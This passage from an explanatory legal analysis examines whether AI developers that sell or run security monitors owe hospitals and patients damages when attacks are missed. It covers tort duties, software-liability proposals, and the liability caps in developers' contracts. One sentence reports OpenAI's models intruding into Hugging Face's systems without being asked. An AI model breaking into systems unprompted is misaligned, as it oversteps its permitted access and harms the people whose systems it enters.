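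Members of Congress turned several of the commission's ideas, but not this one, into amendments to that year's defence bill, according to Nextgov's *The Liability Plan to Hold Software Producers Accountable for Cybersecurity* (2020).

### The 2023 strategy

The Biden administration took up the idea in the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023). Under objective 3.3, it argued that markets often reward companies for selling vulnerable products, and that software makers use their market position to "fully disclaim liability by contract". It promised to work with Congress and industry on a liability law with three main parts:

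- **Limits on disclaimers.** Manufacturers and software publishers with market power could no longer exclude all liability by contract.
- **A standard of care.** Companies would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, and the standard would be higher for software in certain high-risk settings.
- **A safe harbor.** Companies that developed and maintained their software securely would have a shield from liability, based on current best practices such as the Secure Software Development Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

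The administration's wording left sellers ways to limit their liability. A small company without market power could have kept its disclaimers, and even a dominant one might have been able to cap its liability at a modest sum, since a cap is not a full disclaimer. The hospital's developer might have argued that it had no market power, because the hospital can choose among several AI developers. But a hospital is a plausible example of a high-risk setting, and the administration named providers of critical infrastructure among those to whom software makers owe care.

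Dempsey compared the proposal to a 1916 decision by Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, against the Buick Motor Company. Buick had sold a car with a faulty wheel from another supplier, and the driver had bought it from a dealer. Cardozo held Buick responsible anyway, because it could have inspected the finished car. The comparison fits a security company that builds another firm's AI model into its own product, since the security company is better able than the hospital to test the combination. But the Buick case was about bodily injury, so it supports an injured patient's claim against a company she never dealt with more strongly than it supports the hospital's claim for lost revenue.

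The strategy did not change the law. The law firm Pillsbury's *Biden Administration Proposes Cyber Strategy Shift* noted that there was no draft bill yet and no guarantee that Congress would pass one. Legal scholars and think tanks then debated whether to adopt negligence or product liability, and how a safe harbor should work. Musser found that by late 2025 legislators and courts had left the existing law largely unchanged.

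### The 2026 strategy

The Trump administration had different priorities. In June 2025 it revoked much of an order that the Biden administration had issued in its last days to impose more security requirements on federal contractors. On March 6, 2026, the White House released *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026).

The new seven-page strategy's only promise about liability is to "address liability", and it does not specify whose liability or how. The promise comes between commitments to reduce compliance burdens and to align regulators with industry, so it may well mean protecting companies from lawsuits. Channel Dive reports that lighter regulation was the business community's biggest cybersecurity request. But the administration did not expressly reject vendor liability. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted a few days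 after the strategy's release that a promised action plan, which might have settled the question, did not seem to have come out with it.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) calls the strategy's regulatory part one of the clearest departures from the 2023 document. It also notes that the administration dropped a plan to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities. That plan covered rented computers, not AI models, but the concern behind it also arises in the own-model version of the hospital case, where the criminals open an account with the developer.

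### Musser's objection to liability for vulnerabilities

Musser supports some liability for software developers but thinks most proposals would punish the wrong companies. He compares two disasters, each of which he estimates caused roughly $10 billion in damage. In the 2017 NotPetya attack, Russian state hackers inserted malicious code into accounting software from Linkos Group, a Ukrainian company. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' computers. Commentators largely agree that CrowdStrike cut corners and that Linkos could have done almost nothing to stop such a capable attacker. Yet a law covering only vulnerabilities exploited by attackers would expose Linkos to lawsuits but not CrowdStrike.

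This criticism of the general approach is fair, but it applies less to the Solarium bill. Under that bill, Linkos would have been liable only if it had failed to offer a timely patch for a flaw in its product that was public or that it had learned about. A small company attacked by a secret method would have had a good defence. The other half of the criticism still holds, because the bill would do nothing for customers whose machines were crashed by a company's careless update.

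Musser also thinks the line between vulnerabilities and other bugs is too blurred for a law to depend on. A bug that looks harmless can become a vulnerability when someone discovers how to exploit it. AI makes the line even harder to draw. Researchers have shown that a few pieces of tape can make a vision model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The tape doesn't bypass a password or any other security barrier, so it is unclear whether the model has a vulnerability or has just made a mistake.

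His argument about incentives matters most for a monitor. A company liable for an unpatched vulnerability, but not for a patch that broke its customers' systems, would want to release the patch before it was ready. Intel once issued a security fix that slowed some of its processors by up to half. Customers sued for negligence, and the court dismissed those claims under the economic loss rule. A developer might similarly rush out an update to a hospital's monitor to meet the 90-day deadline, even if careful testing would have shown that it locked doctors out of patient records.

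### A duty like a doctor's or a lawyer's

Musser would treat software development more like a profession. A lawyer cannot promise to win, and a client cannot easily judge the quality of the lawyer's work. The law therefore requires lawyers to show the skill and knowledge normal in their profession, and it disfavors contracts that waive that duty. Software customers are in much the same position, because no developer can promise flawless code and most customers never see the code.

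A developer would owe this duty only to its customers and to a few others in what Musser calls "near-privity", a relationship almost as close as a contract. Non-customers could sue for financial loss only if they belonged to a limited group the developer meant to benefit and had relied on its work in a transaction it meant to influence. Musser offers this limit in response to the fear of unlimited liability, but concedes that it would not always be enough, because one bad update can reach millions of paying customers.

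The table applies the Solarium bill and Musser's proposal to the hospital. It assumes that the hospital bought the monitor directly from the developer.

| What happens | Solarium bill | Musser's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor does not recognise the attack | Liable only if this counts as a vulnerability that was known for over 90 days without a patch | Liable if a competent developer would have made or run the monitor better |
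| Attackers disable the monitor through a published flaw that has had no patch for six months | Liable | Probably liable |
| A careless update to the monitor crashes the hospital's systems | Not liable | Liable |
| A patient loses money after thieves steal her records | She cannot sue, because she does not use the monitor | She probably cannot sue, because she is not a customer |

The first row is the central case, and the Solarium bill handles it badly. The bill takes its definition of a vulnerability from a 2015 statute on sharing information about cyber threats, and the hospital would have to persuade a court that failing to notice an attack fits that definition. Musser's approach avoids this problem because liability depends on how the developer behaved. But the hospital would have to prove what a competent developer would have done, which is difficult in a new field where practices change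 every few months.

Neither approach deals well with criminals' use of the developer's own model. The Solarium bill addresses flaws in the product the victim uses. The hospital uses the model too, but the developer's lapse was in letting the criminals misuse it from a separate account. Under Musser's proposal, the developer owes the hospital competent service, which probably doesn't include monitoring other customers. Both approaches would therefore treat own-model harm and an outside attack almost alike. A court that wanted to treat own-model harm more strictly would need another legal basis.

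A hospital might buy its monitor from a security company that built it around a developer's model. The Solarium Commission wanted one responsible company for each product, normally the one whose licence the user accepts, so the hospital would sue the security company. Under Musser's proposal, the hospital might still have a claim against the developer, but only if a court considered their relationship close enough.

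### Industry's objections

Software companies argue that bugs are unavoidable, and the Biden administration conceded that even the most advanced security programmes cannot prevent every vulnerability. Dempsey described the aim as reasonable security, not perfection. Under a negligence rule, the hospital could not win just by showing that the software had a flaw or missed an attack. This answers the companies' objection in principle, but a company that had taken reasonable care might still spend a lot of money proving it in court.

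*That Didn't Take Long*, a commentary on the law firm Wiley's website, made a more practical complaint about the Solarium plan, warning that it might vastly oversimplify how companies create and distribute patches. A mobile phone patch, for instance, may require work from the chip maker and several other firms before it reaches the user. A fixed 90-day limit could punish a company for a delay it did not cause. The limit would work better for a monitor that a developer runs on its own computers, because the developer can usually change the monitor without waiting for anyone else.

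Much commercial software depends on open-source code that volunteers give away, and most reformers would exempt those volunteers from liability. The 2023 strategy would have put responsibility on the company that builds free code into a commercial product, and the Solarium bill excluded products with no way of making money. Musser cites a survey of 123 articles on software liability, none of which favored making open-source developers liable.

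These exemptions are harder to apply to AI companies, which give some products away for commercial reasons. OpenAI's free safety classifier could qualify as open-source work, though OpenAI is not a volunteer developer. Anthropic's monitor costs nothing extra but protects customers who pay for the model, so a court might well decide that the monitor makes money.

Liability for known flaws could also discourage companies from looking for flaws or disclosing them. The Solarium bill would reduce this risk by treating flaws that outsiders report as known, and by requiring companies to publish a disclosure policy and a way to submit reports. This would work less well for a monitor, because outside researchers can examine a program that anyone can buy but may never see the traffic in which a monitor missed an attack. The developer could limit what it officially knows by not investigating the monitor's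 failures very hard.

The cost to small firms is probably the most serious objection. A start-up selling a better monitor may not be able to pay for the lawyers, insurance and records of every test that a large developer can. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also warned against undermining market principles, in comments reproduced in the institute's *Lawmakers split over new national cyber strategy seeking congressional action*. The Biden administration maintained in its strategy that start-ups and other small companies could still compete with market leaders after the shift in liability.

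The Solarium bill's cap would help small firms less than it appears to, because it applies to each lawsuit separately. Musser notes that 425 of the Fortune 500 companies used software from SolarWinds, which suffered a major hack in 2020. If each of them had sued and won the maximum, SolarWinds would have owed almost 64 times its annual revenue. Capping total damages per incident would protect a small company much better, though some victims would recover only part of their losses.

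### Which premises carry over to AI

Musser thinks a law on software liability would cover AI developers too, since nothing in the definition of software requires a program to behave predictably. He accepts that applying it to AI may raise separate problems but does not explore them. The case for protecting customers who can't inspect what they buy is at least as strong for AI as for other software. A hospital that buys a model could learn little about its weaknesses from its billions of numerical settings, even if the developer handed them over. The developer does not fully understand those settings either, but it knows more than the hospital because it has test results and has seen what went wrong for other customers.

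Musser observes that a developer can usually patch an ordinary bug cheaply once it has found it, so the question is how hard it should have looked. This reasoning applies less well to a monitor that misses a certain type of attack, because there may be no such fix. Making the monitor more sensitive can produce more false alarms, and retraining it can introduce new mistakes. A court would have to judge whether the developer balanced these risks reasonably, and a rule based only on the time taken to patch would not help.

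Participants in the earlier debate also assumed that finding flaws was slow. Anthropic has since scanned open-source software and found serious flaws much faster than the maintainers patched them. If such scans become routine, a law based on known vulnerabilities will cover many more flaws than the Solarium Commission expected in 2020, and companies may struggle to repair them all within 90 days. But a company with access to a cheap and effective scanner also has less excuse for never having checked its software for flaws.

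Customers used to share more of the blame for attacks. The Solarium Commission cited a 2015 finding that attackers had almost always exploited vulnerabilities that had been public for over a year, most of which had a patch that the victims had not installed. A hospital that uses a code scanner still has to approve the scanner's suggested repairs. But a developer that runs a monitor for the hospital can install the updates itself, so it has a much weaker case for blaming the hospital if the monitor is out of date.

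The biggest difference is what the customer is paying for. A word processor with a security flaw can still be a good word processor, so its seller can plausibly argue that protection from criminals was never part of the bargain. The hospital, however, bought the monitor only for that protection. This makes a licence that disclaims all responsibility for security much harder to defend, though it doesn't make every missed attack a breach of duty.

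## When a seller of protection owes a duty to prevent harm

A developer whose product misses an attack is liable in negligence only if it had a duty to prevent the harm. Negligence law treats people who cause harm differently from people who fail to prevent it. A careless driver who hits a pedestrian has to compensate her, but a bystander who could easily have pulled her out of the road usually owes her nothing. The developer of a monitor that misses an intrusion looks more like the bystander, except that the hospital was paying it to watch for intrusions.

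### The usual rule

US courts often consult the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 37 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, someone who did not contribute to a risk that another person created generally has no duty to protect others from it. A commentary from PATLA, a Pennsylvania trial lawyers' group, contrasts an insurance inspection company that overlooks a leaking valve, and so fails to stop a danger it did not create, with someone who hands a weapon to an insane person and so helps to create one. The outside-attack version of the hospital case resembles the valve example, and the own-model version is closer to the weapon example.

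Courts make exceptions for some relationships. Musser traces the best-known one to *Kline*, a 1970 case in which a landlord knew of a series of assaults in the building's common areas but stopped employing a doorman. The court held the landlord liable for an attack on a tenant, partly because only the landlord could secure those areas. A developer has similar power over its model, since it can suspend a criminal's account and the hospital cannot. But the landlord's duty depended on crimes it already knew about, and courts have not extended it to preventing crime in general. A Louisiana court later required a very high degree of foreseeability before a business had to post security guards, but a lower degree before it had to take cheaper precautions.

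Musser adds that courts are especially wary of requiring a defendant to stop others from causing a type of harm if the defendant would not be liable for carelessly causing it itself. This is a serious obstacle for the hospital, because most of its losses are of that type under the economic loss rule.

### The undertaking rule

The exception for undertakings fits a monitor best. Someone with no duty to help who takes on the job of protecting another person must do it with reasonable care. The hospital would rely on section 323 of the older Restatement (Second), which covers the person who receives the service, and an injured patient would rely on section 324A, which covers third parties. If the hospital had bought its monitor from a security company that used the developer's technology, the hospital would have no contract with the developer but could try a claim against it under section 324A.

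The California Supreme Court, in *Artiglio v. Corning Inc* (1998), set out what a third party has to prove under section 324A. The defendant must have taken on a service that it should have recognised as necessary to protect others, performed it without reasonable care, and so caused physical harm. At least one of three further conditions must also hold:

- **Increased risk.** The defendant's carelessness made the harm more likely.
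- **A duty taken over.** The defendant had agreed to perform a duty that its customer owed to the injured person.
- **Reliance.** The harm happened because the customer or the injured person relied on the service.

Section 323 is much the same but omits the second condition, because no third party is involved. Neither section requires payment. In *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*, a Kansas court stated the section 323 rule for services given "gratuitously or for consideration". But it also held that a shop need not shelter its customers from a storm they may meet on the way home.

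Section 324A's limit to physical harm matters most for the hospital case. A patient harmed by delayed treatment could sue under that section, but most of the hospital's $40 million loss is financial. Property damage can also count as physical harm, so the hospital might recover for ruined equipment. A court would have to decide whether files scrambled by criminals are damaged property. For its other losses, the hospital would still depend mainly on its contract.

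The table applies the conditions to three kinds of protection. The built-in safeguard is one the developer runs on its own model without promising it to anyone.

| Condition | Monitor sold to the hospital | Free filter | Unpromised built-in safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service to protect someone | Yes | Yes if the developer runs it, doubtful if the hospital downloads and runs it | Doubtful |
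| Increased risk | Depends on what the court compares it with | Depends on what the court compares it with | Hard to show from the safeguard alone |
| A duty taken over | Possible if the hospital hands over its network security | Unlikely | No |
| Reliance | Likely if the hospital cut other defences | Possible | Unlikely, since the hospital may not know about it |

Whether a developer owes a duty to prevent harm can depend more on the form of its product than on the price. A developer that filters a hospital's messages on its own computers is performing a service, even if it charges nothing. If it only publishes a free classifier, it has supplied a tool and may never learn that the hospital has it. Publishing the classifier is closer to giving someone a smoke detector than to agreeing to watch for fires.

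A developer must do more than sell a product to take over its customer's duty. The hospital has its own duty to run its systems with reasonable care for patients. If it hands the whole job to the developer and keeps no security staff, a patient can argue that the developer has taken over that duty. If the developer's monitor only alerts the hospital's own staff, most of the duty stays with the hospital.

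The built-in safeguard fits this rule worst. In the own-model version, it acts on the criminals' account, so the developer's customer is the criminal and the hospital has received no service. Publishing a safety policy would not necessarily change this. In *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), parents had told their son that there was to be no alcohol at a party in their home, but allegedly did nothing to enforce this. The Illinois Supreme Court held that they had not undertaken to protect a teenage guest who died. A developer that announces a safeguard and never builds it would be in a similar position, though a customer who bought the model because of the announcement might have a claim for misrepresentation. A developer that runs the safeguard has done more than the parents, but a victim would still have to show that it did so as a service to someone.

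### Product testers and certifiers

Courts have applied these ideas to organisations that vouch for other companies' products. In January 1963 Allen Hempstead was helping put out a fire at an apartment building in Virginia when an extinguisher exploded and injured him. Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), a non-profit testing organisation, had approved that type of extinguisher, and the label carried UL's name and the word "Inspected". UL had neither made nor sold the extinguisher and had no contract with Hempstead or his employer.

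In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), the federal district court in Delaware found no earlier decision on whether a testing company could be liable to a stranger. It predicted that Virginia's courts would apply section 324A, and refused to dismiss the claim. UL, the testing company, would have to pay if Hempstead proved that it had carelessly approved a dangerous design and that this approval had caused his injury. The judge assumed carelessness only for the purpose of the motion and left the facts for trial.

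In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), decided by the California Court of Appeal, Hanberry alleged that she was badly hurt when she slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor in shoes she had bought that day. She had relied on the Good Housekeeping seal, which Hearst, the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, let advertisers use. Her complaint alleged that Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

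The court held that a company that endorses a product for its own gain must use ordinary care. It let her sue for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a false statement made without reasonable care. Hearst had promised buyers only a replacement or refund, but the court held that this did not limit Hearst's liability for an injury. It rejected her warranty and strict liability claims because Hearst had at most vouched for the general design and had not inspected her particular pair. The court decided only whether her allegations could support a lawsuit, not whether the shoes were unsafe or Hearst had been careless.

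These cases help an injured patient more than they help the hospital, and later courts have not expanded them much. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal described *Hanberry* as the only reported California decision holding a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine, and refused to extend it to ordinary advertising. In *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms, Inc.* (2021), the same court still described the rule as one for people physically injured by a product.

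A defendant must also have taken on the specific task it is accused of performing badly, as the California Supreme Court stressed in *Artiglio*. Later, in *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (2003), the family of a man who had died of cancer argued that UL, by certifying small appliances as safe, had undertaken to protect him from asbestos while he repaired them, but UL won without a trial. Likewise, a developer that agrees to watch a hospital's network for intruders has not agreed to check whether the hospital's backups work.

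The case for a duty is nevertheless stronger for a monitor's developer than for a certifier like UL. UL examined a design before the extinguisher reached the building, whereas the monitor's developer works for the hospital every day and can correct its mistakes. The developer also knows it is protecting the hospital's patients, although it won't know their names.

### Security assessors after a breach

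The cases closest to a missed attack involve Trustwave, a security company that tested businesses' computer systems and investigated breaches. Affinity Gaming, which operated eleven casinos, hired Trustwave in October 2013 after learning of fraud involving customers' credit cards. Affinity alleged that Trustwave wrongly reported the breach as contained, and that a second security firm later found Trustwave had missed much of it.

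In *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave Holdings Inc* (2016), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada let the contract and fraud claims continue. She also accepted that Trustwave's claims to specialised knowledge could have created a special relationship with Affinity, which was enough for a claim of constructive fraud (a breach of trust that the law treats as fraud without proof of bad intent). But she dismissed the gross negligence claim. It failed under Delaware law because Affinity had not identified any duty separate from the contract, and under Nevada law because Affinity had not alleged that its injury was a foreseeable result of Trustwave's conduct. She allowed Affinity to try again, and Mealey's (2016) reported that it filed a new complaint the next month, again alleging negligence. The ruling concerned only the allegations and did not decide whether the investigation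 had been careless.

The hospital would probably face the same difficulty as Affinity. A detailed contract gives a customer the clearest evidence that the developer undertook to protect it, but a court may treat that contract as the only source of the developer's obligations.

After thieves stole 40 million card numbers from Target, two banks that had no contract with Trustwave sued both companies, alleging that Target had outsourced its data security to Trustwave. Two months before the breach, Trustwave had told Target that the retailer met the card industry's standards, according to Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave*. The banks withdrew the suit about a week after filing it and gave no reason. Trustwave denied having monitored Target's network, and both banks kept the right to sue again, according to eWeek's *Banks Drop Lawsuit Against Target, Trustwave*.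 A commentator told Digital Transactions that Trustwave had a duty to the merchant that used its services but none to the banks, though no court ruled on that view in the banks' case.

Two other disputes involved insurers, who can take over a customer's claim after paying for its loss. One followed the theft of about two million card numbers from the payment processor Euronet. In 2016 a Delaware court dismissed the implied-warranty claims against Trustwave but let certain others proceed to the exchange of evidence, according to JD Supra. The other followed a much larger theft from Heartland Payment Systems, for which two insurers had paid $30 million. The insurers filed their negligence claims too late, and in March 2024 a judge found too many disputed facts to decide the remaining contract claims without a trial. Among other things, the parties disagreed about who should have made sure that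 Trustwave's scans covered the payroll program the hacker got in through.

None of these rulings decided whether Trustwave had worked carelessly, so they are weak evidence about how often a security company would lose at trial. But they show that contract and fraud claims got past the first stage more often than negligence claims.

### Customers who lower their guard

A common argument for holding sellers of protection to a stricter standard is that their customers stop protecting themselves. A hospital that buys a monitor may dismiss its night security staff or cancel a competing service. If the monitor then fails, the hospital is worse off than if it had never bought one.

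Suppose the hospital's night staff catch half of all intrusions. A well-run monitor would catch 70% and a carelessly run one 40%. The staff and the monitor miss intrusions independently. The table shows the share of intrusions that at least one of them would catch.

| | Hospital keeps its night staff | Hospital dismisses its night staff |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 50% | 0% |
| Carelessly run monitor | 70% | 40% |
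| Well-run monitor | 85% | 70% |

If the hospital keeps its staff, even the carelessly run monitor raises the catch rate from 50% to 70%. Whether the developer's carelessness "increased the risk" then depends on what the risk is compared with. In *Hempstead*, the judge compared it with what the risk would have been if UL had taken reasonable care. On that approach the developer's carelessness increased the risk, because a carefully run monitor would have raised the catch rate to 85%. Under the Third Restatement, the test is instead whether the risk rose "beyond that which existed without the undertaking". It did not, because the catch rate was only 50% without the monitor.

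Increased risk can be hard to prove. In *Avena v. Avena*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in 2024, the claimants argued that the Coast Guard had broadcast wrong information about a capsized boat and had not sent the nearest helicopter. They lost because they had not shown how these alleged mistakes increased the risk to the man who drowned.

If the hospital dismissed staff because it bought the monitor, the developer's carelessness leaves it catching 40% of intrusions. That is worse than both the original 50% and the 70% a well-run monitor would catch, so the choice of comparison no longer matters. A patient can invoke the hospital's decision even if she had never heard of the monitor. Reliance is therefore a good reason to recognise a duty, but it would not make the developer liable for the 30% of intrusions that a well-run monitor would still miss merely because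 the hospital had hoped for better.

The cases offer some evidence of this kind of reliance. Affinity alleged that it relied on Trustwave's report when it told customers, suppliers and government officials that its breach had been repaired. In *Hempstead*, the county's fire code let an official rely on UL's approval when deciding which extinguishers were suitable for apartment buildings. An insurer that accepted a monitor in place of other precautions would create similar reliance. But none of this shows how much hospitals cut their other precautions when they buy a monitor, and a developer that tells them to keep their staff has a stronger defence than one that advertises the monitor as a replacement.

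The hospital is also better informed than a shopper looking at a seal of approval. It employs people who know that monitors miss attacks, and a court could reduce the damages it recovers if it dismissed its staff without asking what share of attacks the monitor catches.

Reliance also matters when a developer withdraws protection. In *Artiglio*, the California Supreme Court cited an earlier decision that a county sheriff who had reported broken traffic lights had no duty to keep reporting them. A developer could therefore probably end a free service after giving customers time to replace it. Switching the service off while the hospital still believed it was running would be much harder to defend.

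### The objection that a duty punishes help

A company that offers a free filter and runs it badly may owe damages to an injured patient, while a company that offers the hospital no protection owes it nothing if criminals attack with somebody else's model. Giving the company that did nothing the safer legal position seems perverse. *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties* (2011), an article on the website of the defence law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, criticised the Third Restatement's rules on affirmative duties for widening liability.

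*Artiglio* shows why courts worry about making a laboratory liable for uses of its research that nobody had thought of when it published its findings. Dow Chemical had researched the toxicity of silicones since the 1940s for Dow Corning, a company it half owned. Dow Corning began selling silicone breast implants in 1964, and women who said the implants had harmed them later sued Dow Chemical over its research. The California Supreme Court ruled for Dow Chemical, with one justice dissenting, because the company could not have foreseen the risk to the women when it did the research.

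The objection is much weaker for a paid monitor, because the developer can charge for the cost of doing the job properly and is required to take only reasonable care. An offer of help also doesn't always leave people better off, since it may lead the hospital to turn down a more reliable service. The objection is stronger for a free classifier that anyone can download, because its developer earns nothing from it directly and cannot control how people use it. Whether a duty would discourage companies from offering such tools is a separate, empirical question.

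### A duty that comes from making the model

A victim may not need the undertaking rule when the harm involves the developer's own model. A developer that rents out a model capable of breaking into hospitals has arguably helped to create the danger. If so, it could not rely on the rule that bystanders have no duty to help, and it would owe the ordinary duty not to injure others carelessly.

Older cases on dangerous goods offer some support. The judge in *Hempstead* discussed a 1904 Virginia decision about a worker injured when naphtha, a flammable liquid, exploded as he unloaded it from the seller's defective tank car. The worker won even though he had no contract with the seller. The Virginia court said the duty covered anyone who uses a dangerous article negligently or "causes or authorizes its use by another" when injury is likely. A developer authorises others to use its model. But the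 naphtha exploded by accident, whereas the hospital is harmed only because criminals choose to misuse the model.

The analogy is stronger for a model that the developer runs on its own computers. The developer can refuse a request or close an account at any time, whereas a shop that sells a kitchen knife can't take it back when the buyer threatens someone. A company that puts a model online for anyone to download gives up most of that control. It could still owe a duty to consider the danger before release, but a duty to supervise users afterwards would make little sense.

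Even if a court recognised such a duty, the hospital's financial losses would remain a problem. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts expand the developer's duty to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. He would also let a claimant reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model's behaviour closely resembled a crime or an intentional tort.

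The proposal easily covers the July intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, because OpenAI's models broke in without anyone asking them to. The hospital case is less clear, since criminals gave the instructions. But a person who broke into a hospital's network on a criminal's orders would also be committing a crime, so the proposal could plausibly cover this case too. The hospital would then have a claim for its $40 million in the own-model version but not in the outside-attack version. This is an argument for changing the law, and a court following the existing economic loss rule could reject it.

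A duty based on making the model would apply whether or not a hospital had bought the monitor. A hospital that had bought it could also claim that the developer had watched its network carelessly. In *Merklin v. United States*, a 1986 case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, the plaintiff had brought two such claims together over a plant that processed ore belonging to the Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that the commission had failed to inspect the plant properly and that, as the owner of dangerous material, it should have warned people who came into contact with it. The trial court dismissed the suit and he appealed. The hospital's lawyers could likewise plead both duties, but they would have to prove each one separately.

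## Contract limits, warranties and insurance

A hospital that proves a duty and a breach may still recover very little, because its contract probably limits what the developer has to pay. A disclaimer removes most promises about how well the product works. An exclusion rules out certain kinds of loss, such as lost revenue, and a liability cap sets a maximum for the rest.

### What developers' terms provide

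Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, provide the service to business customers "as is", with no warranty that its outputs are accurate or complete. The customer has to decide whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should check it first. Neither side can claim from the other for lost profits, revenue or data, or for the cost of buying a substitute. For other losses, the customer can claim no more in total than the fees it paid over the previous 12 months. These limits apply to negligence and strict product liability as well as to breach of contract, even if Anthropic could have foreseen the loss.

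OpenAI promises a little more. Its May 2025 services agreement warrants that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". If the documentation for a monitor stated that it detected a kind of intrusion, the hospital could rely on that, though a cautious developer will promise little in its documentation. OpenAI also excludes indirect losses and caps liability for other losses at 12 months' payments, but it lifts both limits for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), a record by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, shows that the exception to the cap was still in place in August 2026. Anthropic's terms have no such exception but limit liability only as far as the law permits, so the difference matters only where a court would let a contract excuse gross negligence.

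Both companies send disputes to private arbitration, so few of these disputes will produce published rulings. The law on AI safety products may develop slowly as a result.

The limits are much lower for beta products, which a company offers before it considers them finished. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for these at $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. OpenAI accepts no liability for them, under a clause that ConductAtlas found in OpenAI's January 2026 terms.

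Both companies' code scanners still seem to fall into this category. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* described Claude Security as a beta in December 2026. OpenAI called Codex Security a "research preview" in October, and its *Service terms* (2026) treat previews as beta services. Low limits are reasonable for an experiment but harder to justify for a scanner marketed to large companies, since the developer alone decides when the beta ends. Anthropic has been offering Claude Security customers up to $25,000 a month in free credits, so it evidently expects some of them to use far more than $1,000 worth of scans.

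### What the hospital could recover

If the hospital's contract capped liability at a year's fees for the monitor, the hospital could recover at most $500,000, or 1.25% of its $40 million loss. Anthropic's and OpenAI's caps are based on everything the customer paid for their services, so a hospital that bought the model and the monitor under one such agreement would have a cap of $2.5 million. According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud's cap is the greater of 12 months' fees and $25,000 for paid services, and $5,000 for free ones.

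| Limit in the contract | Most the hospital could recover | Share of its loss |
|---|---|---|
| A year's fees for the monitor | $500,000 | 1.25% |
| A year's fees for the model and the monitor | $2.5 million | 6.25% |
| A year's fees for the model, with a free monitor | $2 million | 5% |
| Google Cloud's cap for free services | $5,000 | 0.0125% |
| Anthropic's cap for beta products | $1,000 | 0.0025% |
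| OpenAI's rule for beta products | Nothing | 0% |

The hospital might recover less than these maximums. If $38 million of its loss is revenue from cancelled operations, the exclusion removes that part first, leaving only $2 million to claim. If the loss came two months into a contract with monthly billing, the hospital would have paid only about $417,000 for both products, and its claim would be capped at that amount.

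Buying the monitor could also weaken a hospital's claim over the model, because Anthropic's cap covers damages "arising out of or related to" its terms. In the own-model version, the hospital could argue that its contract has nothing to do with the developer letting criminals misuse a separate account, but it might lose. The cap would not bind a hospital that had bought nothing from the developer.

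### Alarm companies and gross negligence

Burglar and fire alarm companies have long used contract clauses to limit their liability, and courts usually enforce them. An alarm company charges for watching a building, and its fee has little to do with the value of what is inside. The owner knows that value and can insure it. A developer that charged $500,000 for a monitor could make the same argument if the monitor failed to prevent a $40 million loss.

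The main exception is gross negligence. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court considered a Manhattan skyscraper fire in which the alarm company's dispatcher had ignored signals because he believed the building's system was out of service. The court held that a contract cannot exempt a company from liability for reckless indifference to the rights of others, or cap that liability at a nominal sum. It left a jury to decide whether the alarm company had shown such indifference. It also held that the company owed a duty of care separate from its contract, partly because fire protection affects the public. Affinity's gross negligence claim against Trustwave failed under Delaware law because Trustwave owed no such separate duty.

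Ordinary carelessness is not enough. A year later, in *Colnaghi v. Jewelers Protection Services*, the same court ruled against an art gallery whose alarm company had failed to wire the skylight that thieves came in through. By contrast, in *Abacus Federal Savings Bank v. ADT* (2012), a bank alleged that two security companies had known for weeks or even months that its alarm equipment was malfunctioning and had not investigated. The court accepted that this could be gross negligence. The bank still lost its claim against ADT because their contract required it to recover any losses from its own insurer.

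Most missed attacks probably resemble the unwired skylight. A developer that failed to anticipate a new kind of intrusion may have been careless but hardly reckless, so the cap would apply. The hospital would have a much better case if the developer had known for weeks that the monitor was no longer receiving data from half the hospital's computers.

California law governs Anthropic's contracts with US customers and has similar rules. A statute bars contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that a release generally cannot excuse future gross negligence. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the court held that a company can't cap damages for wilful injury either, but can cap them for an ordinary breach of contract.

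Courts can also refuse to enforce a term as unconscionable, usually because one side had no real chance to bargain and the result was very one-sided. A small clinic that clicked "I agree" might persuade a court of this, but a hospital group with its own lawyers probably could not.

Some releases are invalid because they conflict with public policy. The leading case, *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), involved a hospital that made a patient sign away his right to sue for negligence before admitting him. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the release, partly because patients need hospitals and have little power to negotiate with them. A hospital group may come to need a monitor almost as much as a patient needs a hospital, but it can choose among suppliers. Courts are also reluctant to apply the reasoning in *Tunkl* to contracts between businesses.

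### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest recent test of these limits involves a security product that caused the damage itself. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released an update to its security software that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). CrowdStrike later explained that part of the software was written to take 21 inputs but received only 20. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but customers had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

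Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, affecting roughly 1.3 million people. ASIS International reported that Delta put its out-of-pocket losses at more than $500 million. In October 2024, Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court (Delta Air Lines, 2024). The nine counts included breach of contract, fraud, computer trespass, strict product liability and gross negligence, but not ordinary negligence.

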